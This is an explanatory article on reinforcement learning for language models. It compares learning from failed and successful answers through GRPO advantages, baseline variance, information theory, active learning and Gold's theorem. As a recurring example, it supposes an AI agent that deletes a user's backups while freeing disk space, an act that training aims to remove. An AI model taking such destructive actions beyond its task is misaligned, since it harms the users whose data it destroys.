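# When learning from failures matters more than learning from successes in model training

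## What does it mean to train a model on its failures?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a checker scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a much larger initial stage of training on text, mainly to improve the models at mathematics and programming, where a program can score the answers. Every round produces some successes and some failures, which may not be equally useful for training.

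*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a school problem of this kind as an illustration: Alice has three apples, buys two and gives one away. How many are left? A model samples eight answers, and seven of them reach 4. The eighth correctly computes 3 + 2 = 5, but then adds the last apple instead of subtracting it and gets 6. A checker compares each answer with 4 and gives the seven correct ones a score of 1 and the wrong one a 0. Training can simply make the correct answers more likely, but it is less obvious what it should do with the wrong one.

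### The basic terms

The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over the answers it may give to a prompt. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token the network computes a number, the logit z, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Suppose only three tokens matter at the end of the apple answer: 4 with a logit of 3, 6 with a logit of 1, and 5 with a logit of 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. If whether the answer is correct depends only on this token, the success rate p is 84 percent, the failure rate q = 1 − p is 16 percent, and the most likely result of sampling eight answers is seven correct ones. Real answers can go wrong at any of several hundred tokens, but the same softmax function applies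 at each.

Entropy, −Σ π(v) log π(v), measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. A policy with low entropy is confident, whether or not it is right. Entropy is 0.52 here, against 1.10 if the three tokens were equally likely. Raising the logit of the token 4 from 3 to 6 increases its probability to 99 percent and reduces entropy to 0.06.

A verifier is whatever marks the answers, and the reward is the mark, which here is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Many papers call successes positive samples and failures negative samples. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes verifiers that compare the answer with a known one, run the model's code, or check a constraint such as the required format. The apple problem needs only a comparison with 4. Where no reference answer exists, another language model may act as judge. The mark is crude because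 it covers the whole response. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, every token of a response receives the same reward, so the eighth answer's correct first step, 3 + 2 = 5, gets the same zero as the slip that follows it.

Researchers often report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. From n samples with c correct ones, Zhu and colleagues estimate it for each problem as

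1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For the apple problem pass@1 is 7/8 and pass@2 is already 1, since any two of the eight answers include a right one. Had only one answer in eight been right, pass@1 would be 1/8 and pass@4 one half. High values of k thus give credit for right answers that the model finds only now and then. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64, if it makes the model surer of its usual answers and drives out the occasional right one on harder problems.

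### From a mark to an update

Policy-gradient methods move the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. The basic method is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for small neural networks. Each parameter w changes by

Δw = α (r − b) e

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and b is the baseline, a reference value subtracted from every reward. The last factor, e, is the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled output with respect to w, and it points in the direction that makes this output more likely. The update makes the sampled output more likely if the difference r − b, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

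For the logits, e is easy to calculate from the softmax. When the model has sampled the 6, e is +0.89 for the logit of 6, −0.84 for that of 4 and −0.04 for that of 5. A negative advantage flips the signs, so the update lowers the logit of 6, raises that of 4 by nearly as much, and barely changes that of 5. Penalizing the wrong answer therefore pushes the model toward the right one, 4, even though the update contains no example of a right answer. This works because 4 was already the model's first choice. If the leading alternative had been another wrong number, the same penalty would have pushed the model toward that number.

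The baseline determines which samples change the model. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0, failures have no effect. Williams noted that, for a simple two-action learner, REINFORCE then coincides with a rule already known as "reward-inaction", and compared it with a "reward-penalty" rule under which failures also change the parameters. The choice between ignoring failures and using them therefore predates language models. With a baseline of 1, successes have an advantage of zero and only failures change the model. Yet Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward under any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output, while the baseline changes the noise around that average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that even using a plain average of recent rewards as the baseline can make the updates much less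 erratic.

### Seven right and one wrong

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a widely used method that takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. It samples a group of responses and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. In the apple group the mean is 7/8, or 0.875, and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), about 0.33. Each success stands 0.125 above the mean and gets an advantage of +0.38. The failure stands 0.875 below it and gets −2.65.

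Mroueh derives the general form. With marks of 0 and 1, a success gets +√((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, which in practice means the share of successes in the group. Whichever outcome is rarer carries the larger weight:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
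| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The lone failure in the apple group weighs seven times as much as any one success, and exactly as much as the seven successes together, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Published figures differ slightly between implementations. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.47 and −0.35 for a group with one right answer, which matches a standard deviation computed by dividing by seven instead of eight. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation. Its advantages for the apple group are +0.125 and −0.875, which is still a ratio of seven to one, so dividing by the standard deviation affects only how much this prompt counts relative to the others in the batch.

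As Nan and colleagues point out, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Every reward in the group then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model gets no update. The same holds when every attempt succeeds. The top and bottom rows of the table show these two cases.

All this assumes that the eight answers came from the model being trained. Learning from the current policy's own samples is called on-policy learning, and learning from responses written by an older version, another model or a person is called off-policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that trainers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, so the samples are already slightly off-policy after the first step. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when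 sampled. It also clips that ratio, which limits how far one batch can push a failure down. With a clipping range of 0.2, a 6 that had a probability of 11.4 percent when sampled is no longer pushed down once its probability falls to about 9.1 percent.

### Five uses for a wrong answer

The simplest way to handle failures is to discard them. In rejection sampling, the trainer fine-tunes the model only on the accepted answers, which is much the same as REINFORCE with a baseline of 0. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that one such method, RAFT, performed about as well as GRPO. The paper's ablations traced GRPO's advantage mainly to dropping prompts on which every response was wrong, which suggests that more failures don't always help.

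The trainer can also make a failed response less likely by giving it a negative advantage. GRPO does this while making successful responses more likely. Zhu and colleagues trained models on failures alone and got surprisingly good results.

Preference training pairs the failure with a success. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes an accepted answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt and minimises a loss that Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, write in this form:

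−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

Here π₀ is a frozen reference model, often the model before this training. The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers and falls as that gap widens, so it can fall even while the right answer loses probability, provided the wrong one loses more.

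A model can learn from a failure by imitating a correction of it. For *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), An, Ma and colleagues collected faulty solutions from several language models and had GPT-4 find the bad step, explain it and repair it. Fine-tuning on these corrections paired with the mistakes, along with ordinary worked solutions, worked better than fine-tuning on the worked solutions alone. Later methods don't use a stronger model as the teacher. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) turns a model's own failed attempts into examples of self-correction. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model revise its answer after a critique, then trains it to give the revised answer on the first attempt.

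*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) combines correction with pushing down. Its method shows the model feedback on its failed answer but doesn't ask for a new one. Instead, it recomputes the probability of each token in the old answer with the feedback in view, and uses the change in log-probability as that token's advantage. In the apple case, the mistaken plus sign would probably lose probability while 3 + 2 = 5 kept most of its own, a distinction that a single mark for the whole answer can't make. On competitive programming problems, the method reached 48.8 percent accuracy, against 41.2 percent for GRPO. Some of that gain comes from the extra information in error messages, but the method also beat GRPO, by 70.2 to 66.6 percent, on science and tool-use tasks where it had only the marks and the model's other, successful attempts.

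Finally, the failure can go into the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *MedEvo* (2026) lists Reflexion and Self-Refine as methods in which a model reads comments on its earlier attempt before trying again. Small models may repeat the failure instead of correcting it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on tasks that require calls to software tools, and including a failed call and its error message in the text made all six more likely to write that call again. When the models always chose their most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19 percent of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call in the text, which outweighed any effect of the error message.

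Most of what follows concerns pushing down failures, which means making them less likely. This requires only a grade for each response, not a teacher or written feedback. GRPO and related methods do this to a failure whenever its group also contains a success.

### One right answer, or one forbidden act

The apple problem has one right answer and infinitely many wrong ones. A success shows the model the right answer, while a failure with the answer 6 rules out only 6 and leaves 5, 7 and every other number possible. The failure therefore helps only to the extent that the model already has a good idea of what else to try.

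In other tasks, a failure is more informative than a success. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free up space on a disk. The agent could do this in thousands of acceptable ways, but deleting the backups is not one of them. A success shows only one of the many harmless methods, while a failure in which the agent deletes the backups shows exactly the behavior that training is meant to remove.

In the position paper *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, which reports no experiments, Cheng (2026) bases the case for failures on this second shape. Cheng argues that people's preferences depend on context and can't be listed in full, whereas prohibitions are separate, checkable and finite, so each one permanently rules out part of the space of responses. This reasoning fits the deleted backups well but not arithmetic, although Cheng also uses it to explain the success of failure-only training in mathematics.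 A sum has infinitely many wrong answers, so listing them would never narrow the options to 4. The model has to find the right answer from what it already knows, according to Zhu and colleagues' analysis of their own result. Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions.

The formulas are the same for both shapes, but their inputs are very different. For a forbidden act, the failure rate is the behaviour rate, ε, which is the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. If the agent deletes the backups once in 100,000 attempts, only about one in 12,500 groups of eight will contain a deletion. GRPO will give that deletion an advantage of −2.65, the same as the wrong sum. Every other group contains only successes, so all its responses get an advantage of zero.

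## If successes and failures push the same way on average, what makes them differ?

Williams showed that the baseline does not affect the average update. Training on successes alone (a baseline of 0) and training on failures alone (a baseline of 1) therefore push the model in the same direction on average, even though a failure contains no example of a right answer. The proof is short, and its assumptions show where the two kinds of training can differ.

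### Why the averages match

The score of a response y is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, s(y) = ∇ log π(y). (It has nothing to do with the verifier's mark.) The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so a change that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely by the same total. The score therefore averages to zero under the policy:

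Σ π(y) s(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Let μ⁺ be the mean score over successes and μ⁻ the mean score over failures. Splitting the sum by outcome gives p μ⁺ + q μ⁻ = 0. The first term is also the gradient of the success rate, because p is the sum of π(y) over all successful responses. Hence

∇p = p μ⁺ = −q μ⁻

Making successes more likely and making failures less likely have the same average effect, and both follow the gradient of the success rate p. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) states the same identity using the mean score, which is ∇p/p over successes and −∇p/q over failures, where q = 1 − p is the failure rate.

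For example, the table shows how far each sampled answer to the apple problem moves the logits of the three tokens when training rewards a 4 or penalizes a 6 or a 5. The changes are before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Logit of | Model samples 4 (84.4%) | Model samples 6 (11.4%) | Model samples 5 (4.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.156 | +0.844 | +0.844 |
| 6 | −0.114 | −0.886 | +0.114 |
| 5 | −0.042 | +0.042 | −0.958 |

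Success-only training uses the first column of numbers, and failure-only training uses the other two. When the numbers are weighted by how often the model samples each answer, both methods give +0.132 for the 4, −0.096 for the 6 and −0.035 for the 5. A single penalty for a 6 makes the wrong answer 5 slightly more likely, but the model also sometimes samples 5, and the penalties for those samples more than cancel the increase.

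### How the baseline divides the work

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, a 2025 paper on training for pass@k, separates the update into an average gradient over correct responses and one over wrong responses. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) builds on this split. If each success has weight w⁺ and each failure has weight w⁻, the success mass is p w⁺ and the failure mass is q w⁻. The average update is the success mass times μ⁺ minus the failure mass times μ⁻. With an advantage of r − b, the masses are p(1 − b) and qb, so by the identity the successes contribute (1 − b)∇p and the failures contribute b∇p. The total is ∇p for any baseline b, and b is the failures' share of it.

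| Training rule | Baseline | Success mass | Failure mass | Failures' share of the average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only | 0 | p | 0 | none |
| Failure-only | 1 | 0 | q | all |
| Baseline at the success rate | p | pq | pq | p |

In the last row, successes and failures have equal masses but usually unequal shares, because the rarer outcome has the longer mean score vector. If a model succeeds nine times out of ten, its failures supply 90 percent of the average update. On prompts that the model usually gets right, GRPO therefore already learns mostly from failures, because it uses a group-average baseline.

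Estimating that baseline from a group of responses does little harm. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that including a response's own reward in the group average only shrinks the expected update, to 7/8 of its size for a group of eight. When there are only two possible rewards, dividing by the standard deviation does not change the expected update's direction. With more than two, it can make the expected update point in a different direction from the gradient, as *GradAlign* (2026) shows with a three-answer example.

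*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the identity on science problems by replacing GRPO's baseline with 0 or 1. Both versions reached about the same pass@1 as standard GRPO, whether the training set had 8 problems or 1,024. The set-up suited the identity because the researchers took one gradient step per batch, did not divide by response length, and used only problems that the untrained model had solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. Zhu and colleagues found that failure-only training did better than success-only training, but they worked on mathematics and saw the advantage mainly in pass@k at high k. They also split each batch of 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, so most of their updates used samples from a slightly older policy. Given these differences, both results may be right.

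### The same average with different noise

A trainer never sees the average update, only an estimate from a limited number of samples. Let E⁺ be the mean squared length of the score over successes and E⁻ the same for failures. Decugis and colleagues give the mean squared length of a one-sample update as

p(1 − b)² E⁺ + q b² E⁻

The variance is the mean squared length of the gradient estimate minus the squared length of ∇p. The subtracted term is the same for every baseline and usually small for long responses. If we ignore it and assume that the scores of successes and failures have the same mean squared length E, the variance is pE for success-only training, qE for failure-only training, and pqE with the baseline at p.

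| Success rate p | Success-only | Failure-only | Baseline at p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10E | 0.90E | 0.09E |
| 0.5 | 0.50E | 0.50E | 0.25E |
| 0.9 | 0.90E | 0.10E | 0.09E |

At a success rate of 0.1, failure-only training needs nine times as many sampled responses as success-only training to estimate the same direction equally well. At 0.9, success-only training needs nine times as many. Each example of the rarer outcome is more informative because the mean score for that outcome is larger, while the noise is about the same. When p = 0.1, the mean score is 10∇p for a success and about −1.1∇p for a failure, so it takes 81 failures to estimate the direction as precisely as one success does. Because the model produces nine failures for each success, the difference in sampled responses is ninefold rather than 81-fold.

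At either extreme, therefore, discarding the common outcome raises the variance only slightly, from 0.09E to 0.10E, while discarding the rare outcome raises it tenfold. At a success rate of one half, discarding either outcome doubles the variance.

### When the scores differ in size

The assumption of equal score sizes is badly wrong for a single choice between a few options. *ABC* (2026) considers a policy with one parameter and two options, one right and one wrong. A success has a score of 1 − p and a failure a score of −p. At p = 0.9, the variance is 0.0009 for success-only training, 0.0576 with the baseline at p (64 times as much), and 0.0729 for failure-only training. The common outcome gives the steadier estimate here because every success gives the same small push, while failures give rare, large ones.

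The apple table has the same problem. The mean squared length of the push is about 0.04 for a success and 1.5 for a failure. But a real answer contains many other tokens, most of which don't affect the mark. If there are 300 such tokens, each as uncertain as the final one, they add about 82 to both figures, making them nearly equal. The variance is then about 69 for success-only training, 13 for failure-only training and 11 with the baseline at p. So the rule that the rarer outcome carries more signal applies to long responses, where most of the noise comes from tokens unrelated to success.

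The sizes can differ even in long responses. Decugis and colleagues note that failures are often longer, for example because they run into the length limit, and that failures in their runs contained lower-probability tokens. Both differences make E⁻ larger than E⁺. If failures are 1.4 times as long and each token contributes 1.35 times as much, E⁻ is about 1.9 times E⁺. Failure-only training is then less noisy only when the success rate is above about 66 percent, instead of 50 percent.

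Opinions differ on how much this matters for the choice of baseline. Han and Hu argue that the average reward may be far from the best baseline, because reward is correlated with length and longer responses have larger scores. Decugis and colleagues calculate that, with this baseline, the mean squared update stays within 10 percent of the minimum at every success rate if E⁻ is between 0.54 and 1.86 times E⁺. When one is three times the other, the average excess over the minimum is 24 percent. The average reward therefore looks like a safe baseline unless one outcome's scores are at least about twice the size of the other's.

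### Where the equality fails

The identity holds for the average over unlimited samples from the current policy, and a small group can be far from that average. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that all K responses to a prompt fail as (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the success rate. For groups of eight, this is 43 percent at a success rate of 0.1 and 92 percent at 0.01. Success-only training gets no update from such a group. Failure-only training with a baseline of 1 lowers the probability of the eight wrong answers, but the group has no success to show which answers should become more likely instead.

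Dividing each response's update by its length also breaks the identity, because the weighted scores no longer average to zero. In an example of Schwab's, a model fails in 100 steps with probability 0.1, succeeds in one step with probability 0.1, and succeeds in 100 steps with probability 0.8. The division gives the short success 100 times the weight of the long one. So much probability shifts from the long success to the short one that the average update lowers the success rate, even when the baseline exactly equals the success rate of 0.9. The update from successes alone lowers the success rate, while the update from failures alone raises it. Schwab also proves that this reversal requires length to vary within the successes or within the failures, and that a difference in average length between the two groups isn't enough.

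Repeated steps on old data cause a similar imbalance. Suppose a policy succeeded half the time when it produced a batch and would now succeed 80 percent of the time. The exact correction multiplies each success by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each failure by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In the two-option model, success-only and failure-only training then both push the parameter up by 0.16. If the trainer holds these ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 to limit noise, the push becomes 0.12 for success-only training and 0.32 for failure-only training. Han and Hu show that such limits generally make the update depend on the baseline. They also point out that even the first step on a fresh batch may not be exactly on-policy, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

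The identity also holds only at the current policy, so it can't be used to predict where long training on a fixed set of responses will end. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) compares the end points with unlimited data. Success-only training multiplies each response's original probability by its chance of success, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two responses are equally likely at first and succeed 90 and 30 percent of the time, their probabilities end at 75 and 25 percent, and the overall success rate rises from 60 to 75 percent. Adding a term that pushes successes above failures by a set margin can raise it further. The paper proves that for one-step decisions the combination does at least as well as success-only training if the margin and the weight on successes are large enough. With a small margin it can do worse, and the paper constructs a multi-step task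 in which success-only training does better at every setting.

Another difference comes from the optimizer. Adam, a standard choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Noise makes gradients larger, so it shrinks the useful part of each step. At a success rate of 0.1, failure-only gradients are typically about three times as large as success-only ones, almost entirely because of noise, so the useful part of each step is about a third as large as with successes only.

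Adam also changes what happens to tokens that the model almost never samples. Each success lowers their logits slightly, and each failure raises them slightly. In plain gradient descent, these small pushes are offset on average by the large ones that occur when the model does sample such a token. Adam enlarges the small, frequent pushes, so they no longer cancel out. Extra failure mass then raises the logits of unlikely tokens across the board, and extra success mass lowers them. Decugis and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of Adam. In models they trained with unequal success and failure masses, the main change to the output layer had the same sign for more than 99.9 percent of the vocabulary.

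Verifier errors leave the two averages equal, but both then follow the gradient of the verifier's acceptance rate instead of the true success rate. If the verifier misjudges a random 5 percent of responses, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks by a tenth. With the same error rate and a true success rate of 1 percent, only about 16 percent of accepted responses would be correct, while more than 99.9 percent of rejected ones would be wrong. Random errors therefore contaminate the rarer outcome most, even though it should carry the most signal per sample.

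Finally, the average includes outcomes that a training run may never sample. If an agent deletes the backups once in 100,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance of containing no deletion. Failure-only training then gets no update. Success-only training makes 1,000 harmless responses more likely, and its update is almost entirely noise. If the scores are of equal size, success-only training would need about 100,000 times as many samples as failure-only training to estimate the push against deletion equally precisely. If the baseline equals the success rate, 99.999 percent of that push comes from the deletions.

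## How much information does one success or one failure carry?

In the gradient calculation, a single example of the rarer outcome usually counted for more. Information theory gives a similar result from the probabilities alone. An event with probability P carries −log₂ P bits of information, so an unlikely event carries more than a likely one. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The verifier marks each response as acceptable or not, so a success, which has probability p, carries −log₂ p bits, and a failure, which has probability q, carries −log₂ q bits.

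### One right option among many

If a question has K options, exactly one of them right, and a learner has no idea which, a guess succeeds with probability 1/K. A success reduces the K candidates to one and carries log₂ K bits, while a failure removes a single candidate and carries log₂(K/(K − 1)) bits. With two options, each outcome carries 1 bit, because ruling out one option reveals the other. With 1,024 options, a success carries 10 bits and a failure carries 0.0014 bits, about 7,000 times less.

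Lecture slides from the University of Liège illustrate this with a game from David MacKay's textbook, in which a player looks for a submarine hidden in one square of an eight-by-eight grid. A hit on the first shot gives 6 bits of information, and a miss gives 0.0227. After 32 misses on different squares, the player has gained a total of 1 bit, and a hit on the next shot gives the remaining 5. A second shot at the same empty square adds no information, and neither does a model's second attempt if it gives the same wrong answer.

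In another game on the slides, the player finds a number from 0 to 63 by asking yes-or-no questions. Each question splits the remaining numbers in half and gives exactly 1 bit, so six questions are enough. The submarine player needs the same 6 bits but takes 32.5 shots on average, because almost every shot has a predictable result.

### One forbidden option among many

In the reverse case, exactly one of the 1,024 commands an agent might run deletes the backups, and the learner doesn't know which. A failure identifies that command and carries 10 bits of information, while a success only rules out one command.

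| Task | Options | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right option | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One right option | 64 | 6 | 0.023 |
| One right option | 1,024 | 10 | 0.0014 |
| One forbidden option | 64 | 0.023 | 6 |
| One forbidden option | 1,024 | 0.0014 | 10 |

For the agent that deletes the backups once in 100,000 attempts, a deletion carries 16.6 bits and a harmless attempt 0.000014.

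These figures measure how surprising a success or failure is, which can differ from how much it helps. Suppose a learner gives one answer a 90 percent chance of being right and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over 1,000 alternatives. If it tries the likeliest answer and succeeds, the success carries only 0.15 bits but tells the learner the right answer. A failure carries 3.3 bits but leaves 1,000 equally likely candidates, so the learner's uncertainty rises from about 1.5 bits to 10. With only one alternative, the same 3.3-bit failure would have revealed the right answer. This problem does not arise when the agent must learn to avoid a forbidden act, because the failure is itself an example of what to avoid.

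### The average peaks at one half

Weighting each outcome's information by its probability gives the expected information per sample:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

Its derivative with respect to p is log₂(q/p), which is zero only when p and q are equal. The maximum is therefore 1 bit, at a success rate of one half.

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Expected bits per sample | Share from successes |
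|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 62% |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 82% |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 87% |

For success rates above one half, the same numbers apply with successes and failures swapped. A rare outcome carries a lot of information when it occurs, but a prompt on which it is rare gives little information per attempt on average, because nearly all attempts produce the predictable outcome.

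Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* that other measures of the training signal also peak at a success rate of 1/2. One is the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, which is 99 percent at a success rate of 1/2, 90 percent at 1/4 and 66 percent at 1/8. Another is the number of success-failure pairs in the group, which is 16 when the group splits four to four and 7 when it splits one to seven.

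The researchers then tried to bring groups of attempts closer to an even split between successes and failures. If only one or two of eight attempts succeeded, the model made new attempts starting from the opening of a successful one. If six or seven succeeded, it started from the opening of a failed one. The researchers trained the model only on what it wrote after the opening. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the best score of ordinary training in 66 hours instead of 133. A 32-billion-parameter model took 173 hours instead of 268. Some of the time was saved because the model didn't have to generate the openings.

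The method made training faster but did little for the best score. The smaller model's peak score rose from 27.4 to 29.5 percent, while the larger model peaked at 42.2 percent with the method and 42.6 percent with ordinary training. In a mathematics experiment, ordinary training took 211 steps to converge. Giving the model a head start on hard problems cut this to 186 steps, and adding a handicap on easy problems cut it to 110. Most of the gain therefore appeared only when the method produced more failures on problems the model usually solved. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues caution that their measures cover only the marks, and that the size of the gradient also depends on the responses.

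The information in the marks is also different from the entropy of the policy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 2026 paper on how training changes entropy, splits the entropy of the responses exactly into three parts:

H(response) = H(p) + p H(response | success) + q H(response | failure)

The last two terms measure the variety among successes and among failures. In the apple problem the policy's entropy is 0.76 bits (the earlier figure of 0.52 used natural logarithms). Of this, 0.63 bits is uncertainty about the mark and 0.13 is variety among the wrong answers. A policy can be very uncertain even when its marks are almost perfectly predictable. A model that guesses evenly among 1,024 answers has 10 bits of entropy, but only 0.011 bits of that is uncertainty about the mark. The rest is uncertainty about which wrong answer it will give.

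### The cost of finding the first failure

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples from an unlabelled pool to have labelled. It aims to learn an accurate rule from few labels, since labelling takes money or effort. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, uses points on a line to explain how many labels this can save. If every point below an unknown threshold is safe and every point above it is unsafe, the learner can get the middle point labelled, discard half the line and repeat. *Activized Learning* (2011) puts the number of labels at log₂(m) + 1 for a pool of m points, so a pool of 1,024 points needs 11 labels instead of 1,024.

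This saving largely disappears when the unsafe points form a small region somewhere along the line. If the region covers 0.001 of the line, a random query hits it once in 1,000 tries on average. There is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 queries all miss it, and a 5 percent chance that 3,000 do.

Once the learner has found one unsafe point, it needs few queries to locate the edges of the region. If it knows the region's width, each edge must lie within 0.001 of that point. Halving that interval seven times narrows it to less than 0.00001, so 14 queries locate both edges. A learner that doesn't know the width can search between the point and each end of the line, which takes at most 34 queries. In both cases, nearly all of the queries go to finding the first unsafe point. Each safe answer before it carries 0.0014 bits, the first unsafe answer carries 10 bits, and each answer in the search for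 the edges carries about 1 bit.

Choosing the early queries cleverly makes little difference. Dasgupta proves this by dividing the line into equal pieces, here 1,000, any one of which could be the unsafe region. A safe answer rules out one piece and leaves the other 999 equally likely, so the learner has to try about half the pieces to have an even chance of finding the region. A systematic sweep takes about 500 queries on average instead of 1,000, but no strategy can bring the average down to a few dozen.

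The exception is when the learner can request labels that are less predictable for related examples. In another of Dasgupta's examples, the boundary that cuts off a tiny region of the ordinary data also divides a second, unusual kind of data in half. The learner finds the boundary by binary search on the unusual data, uses it to locate the tiny region, and then marks that region's edges. This takes few labels, but it requires a known rule connecting the two kinds of data and a pool of examples large enough to contain the unusual kind.

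Another solution is to have someone search for the first example. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a hate speech filter. A random batch of text probably contains no hate speech, but a web search quickly finds some. In the paper's model, a search returns an example that every rule still under consideration gets wrong. If the line has k separate unsafe regions, the paper's algorithm needs at most k + log₂(1/e) searches to reach an error rate of e. For five regions and an error rate of 0.00001, that is about 22 searches, plus a number of ordinary labels that grows slowly as the target error shrinks. More regions require more searches because finding the edges of one does not show where the next one is.

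In on-policy training, the agent has neither option, so it makes 100,000 attempts on average before it first deletes the backups. Even then, the deletion doesn't provide a line along which to search for edges, and other harmful commands may look nothing like it.

### When correct examples are not enough

Failures can also be indispensable for a reason unrelated to rarity. The classic result comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*, in which a language is a set of strings. The learner sees strings from an unknown language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if its guess is right from some point on and never changes, even if the learner can't tell when it has reached that point.

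Gold proved that for some classes of languages, no learner can always identify the right language from correct examples alone. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof for any class that contains an endless chain of ever larger languages and the language that combines them all. For example, let language n contain the whole numbers from 1 to n, and let one more language contain every whole number. An adversary shows the number 1 until the learner guesses language 1, then the number 2 until the learner guesses language 2, and so on. If the learner never reaches the right guess at some stage, it has failed to identify that stage's language. If it reaches the right guess at every stage, the adversary eventually shows every whole number, and the learner keeps changing its guess forever instead of settling on the language that contains them all.

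The difficulty comes from guesses that are too large. Every number in language 7 (the numbers 1 to 7) also belongs to the language of all whole numbers, so no success can rule out the larger language, but a single failure can. Once a teacher also marks numbers that do not belong, the learner can find the right language by guessing all whole numbers until the first rejection, and after that guessing the numbers below the smallest rejected one. For language 7, this rule reaches the right answer as soon as the teacher rejects 8. Rejecting 1,000,000 would still leave 999,999 possible languages, so the most useful failures are numbers just above the largest one in the language.

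*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. The detector receives examples and can check whether the model would produce any given statement, but it can't look up which statements are true. It must determine, in the limit, whether everything the model produces is true.

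They prove that a detector given only true statements as examples can succeed for exactly those collections of possible truths that Gold's learner could identify. The harder half of the proof turns a hallucination detector into a language learner. The learner runs the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's output. The true examples eventually eliminate candidates that leave out something true, and the detector eliminates candidates that include something false. The learner always guesses the first remaining candidate, which is eventually the right one. Gold's learner fails on most collections, so the detector does too.

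If the detector also receives false statements marked as false, it can succeed for every countable collection. It ignores the true statements, checks each known falsehood against the model's output, and reports a hallucination if one matches. If the model hallucinates, one of its falsehoods will eventually appear among the examples.

### Why the theorems do not settle how to train a model

Karbasi and colleagues regard their result as theoretical support for training with human feedback. It shows that labelled errors can make an otherwise impossible detection task possible, but not that a gradient update from a failure is better than one from a success. The theorem assumes error-free labels, unlimited computation and a sequence that eventually includes every false statement. The paper sets no limit on how long the detector must wait and leaves open how many negative examples it needs. The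 theorem also treats a model as a fixed set of statements it can produce. A softmax gives every string some probability, so by that standard every language model hallucinates, and training can only make the false statements less likely.

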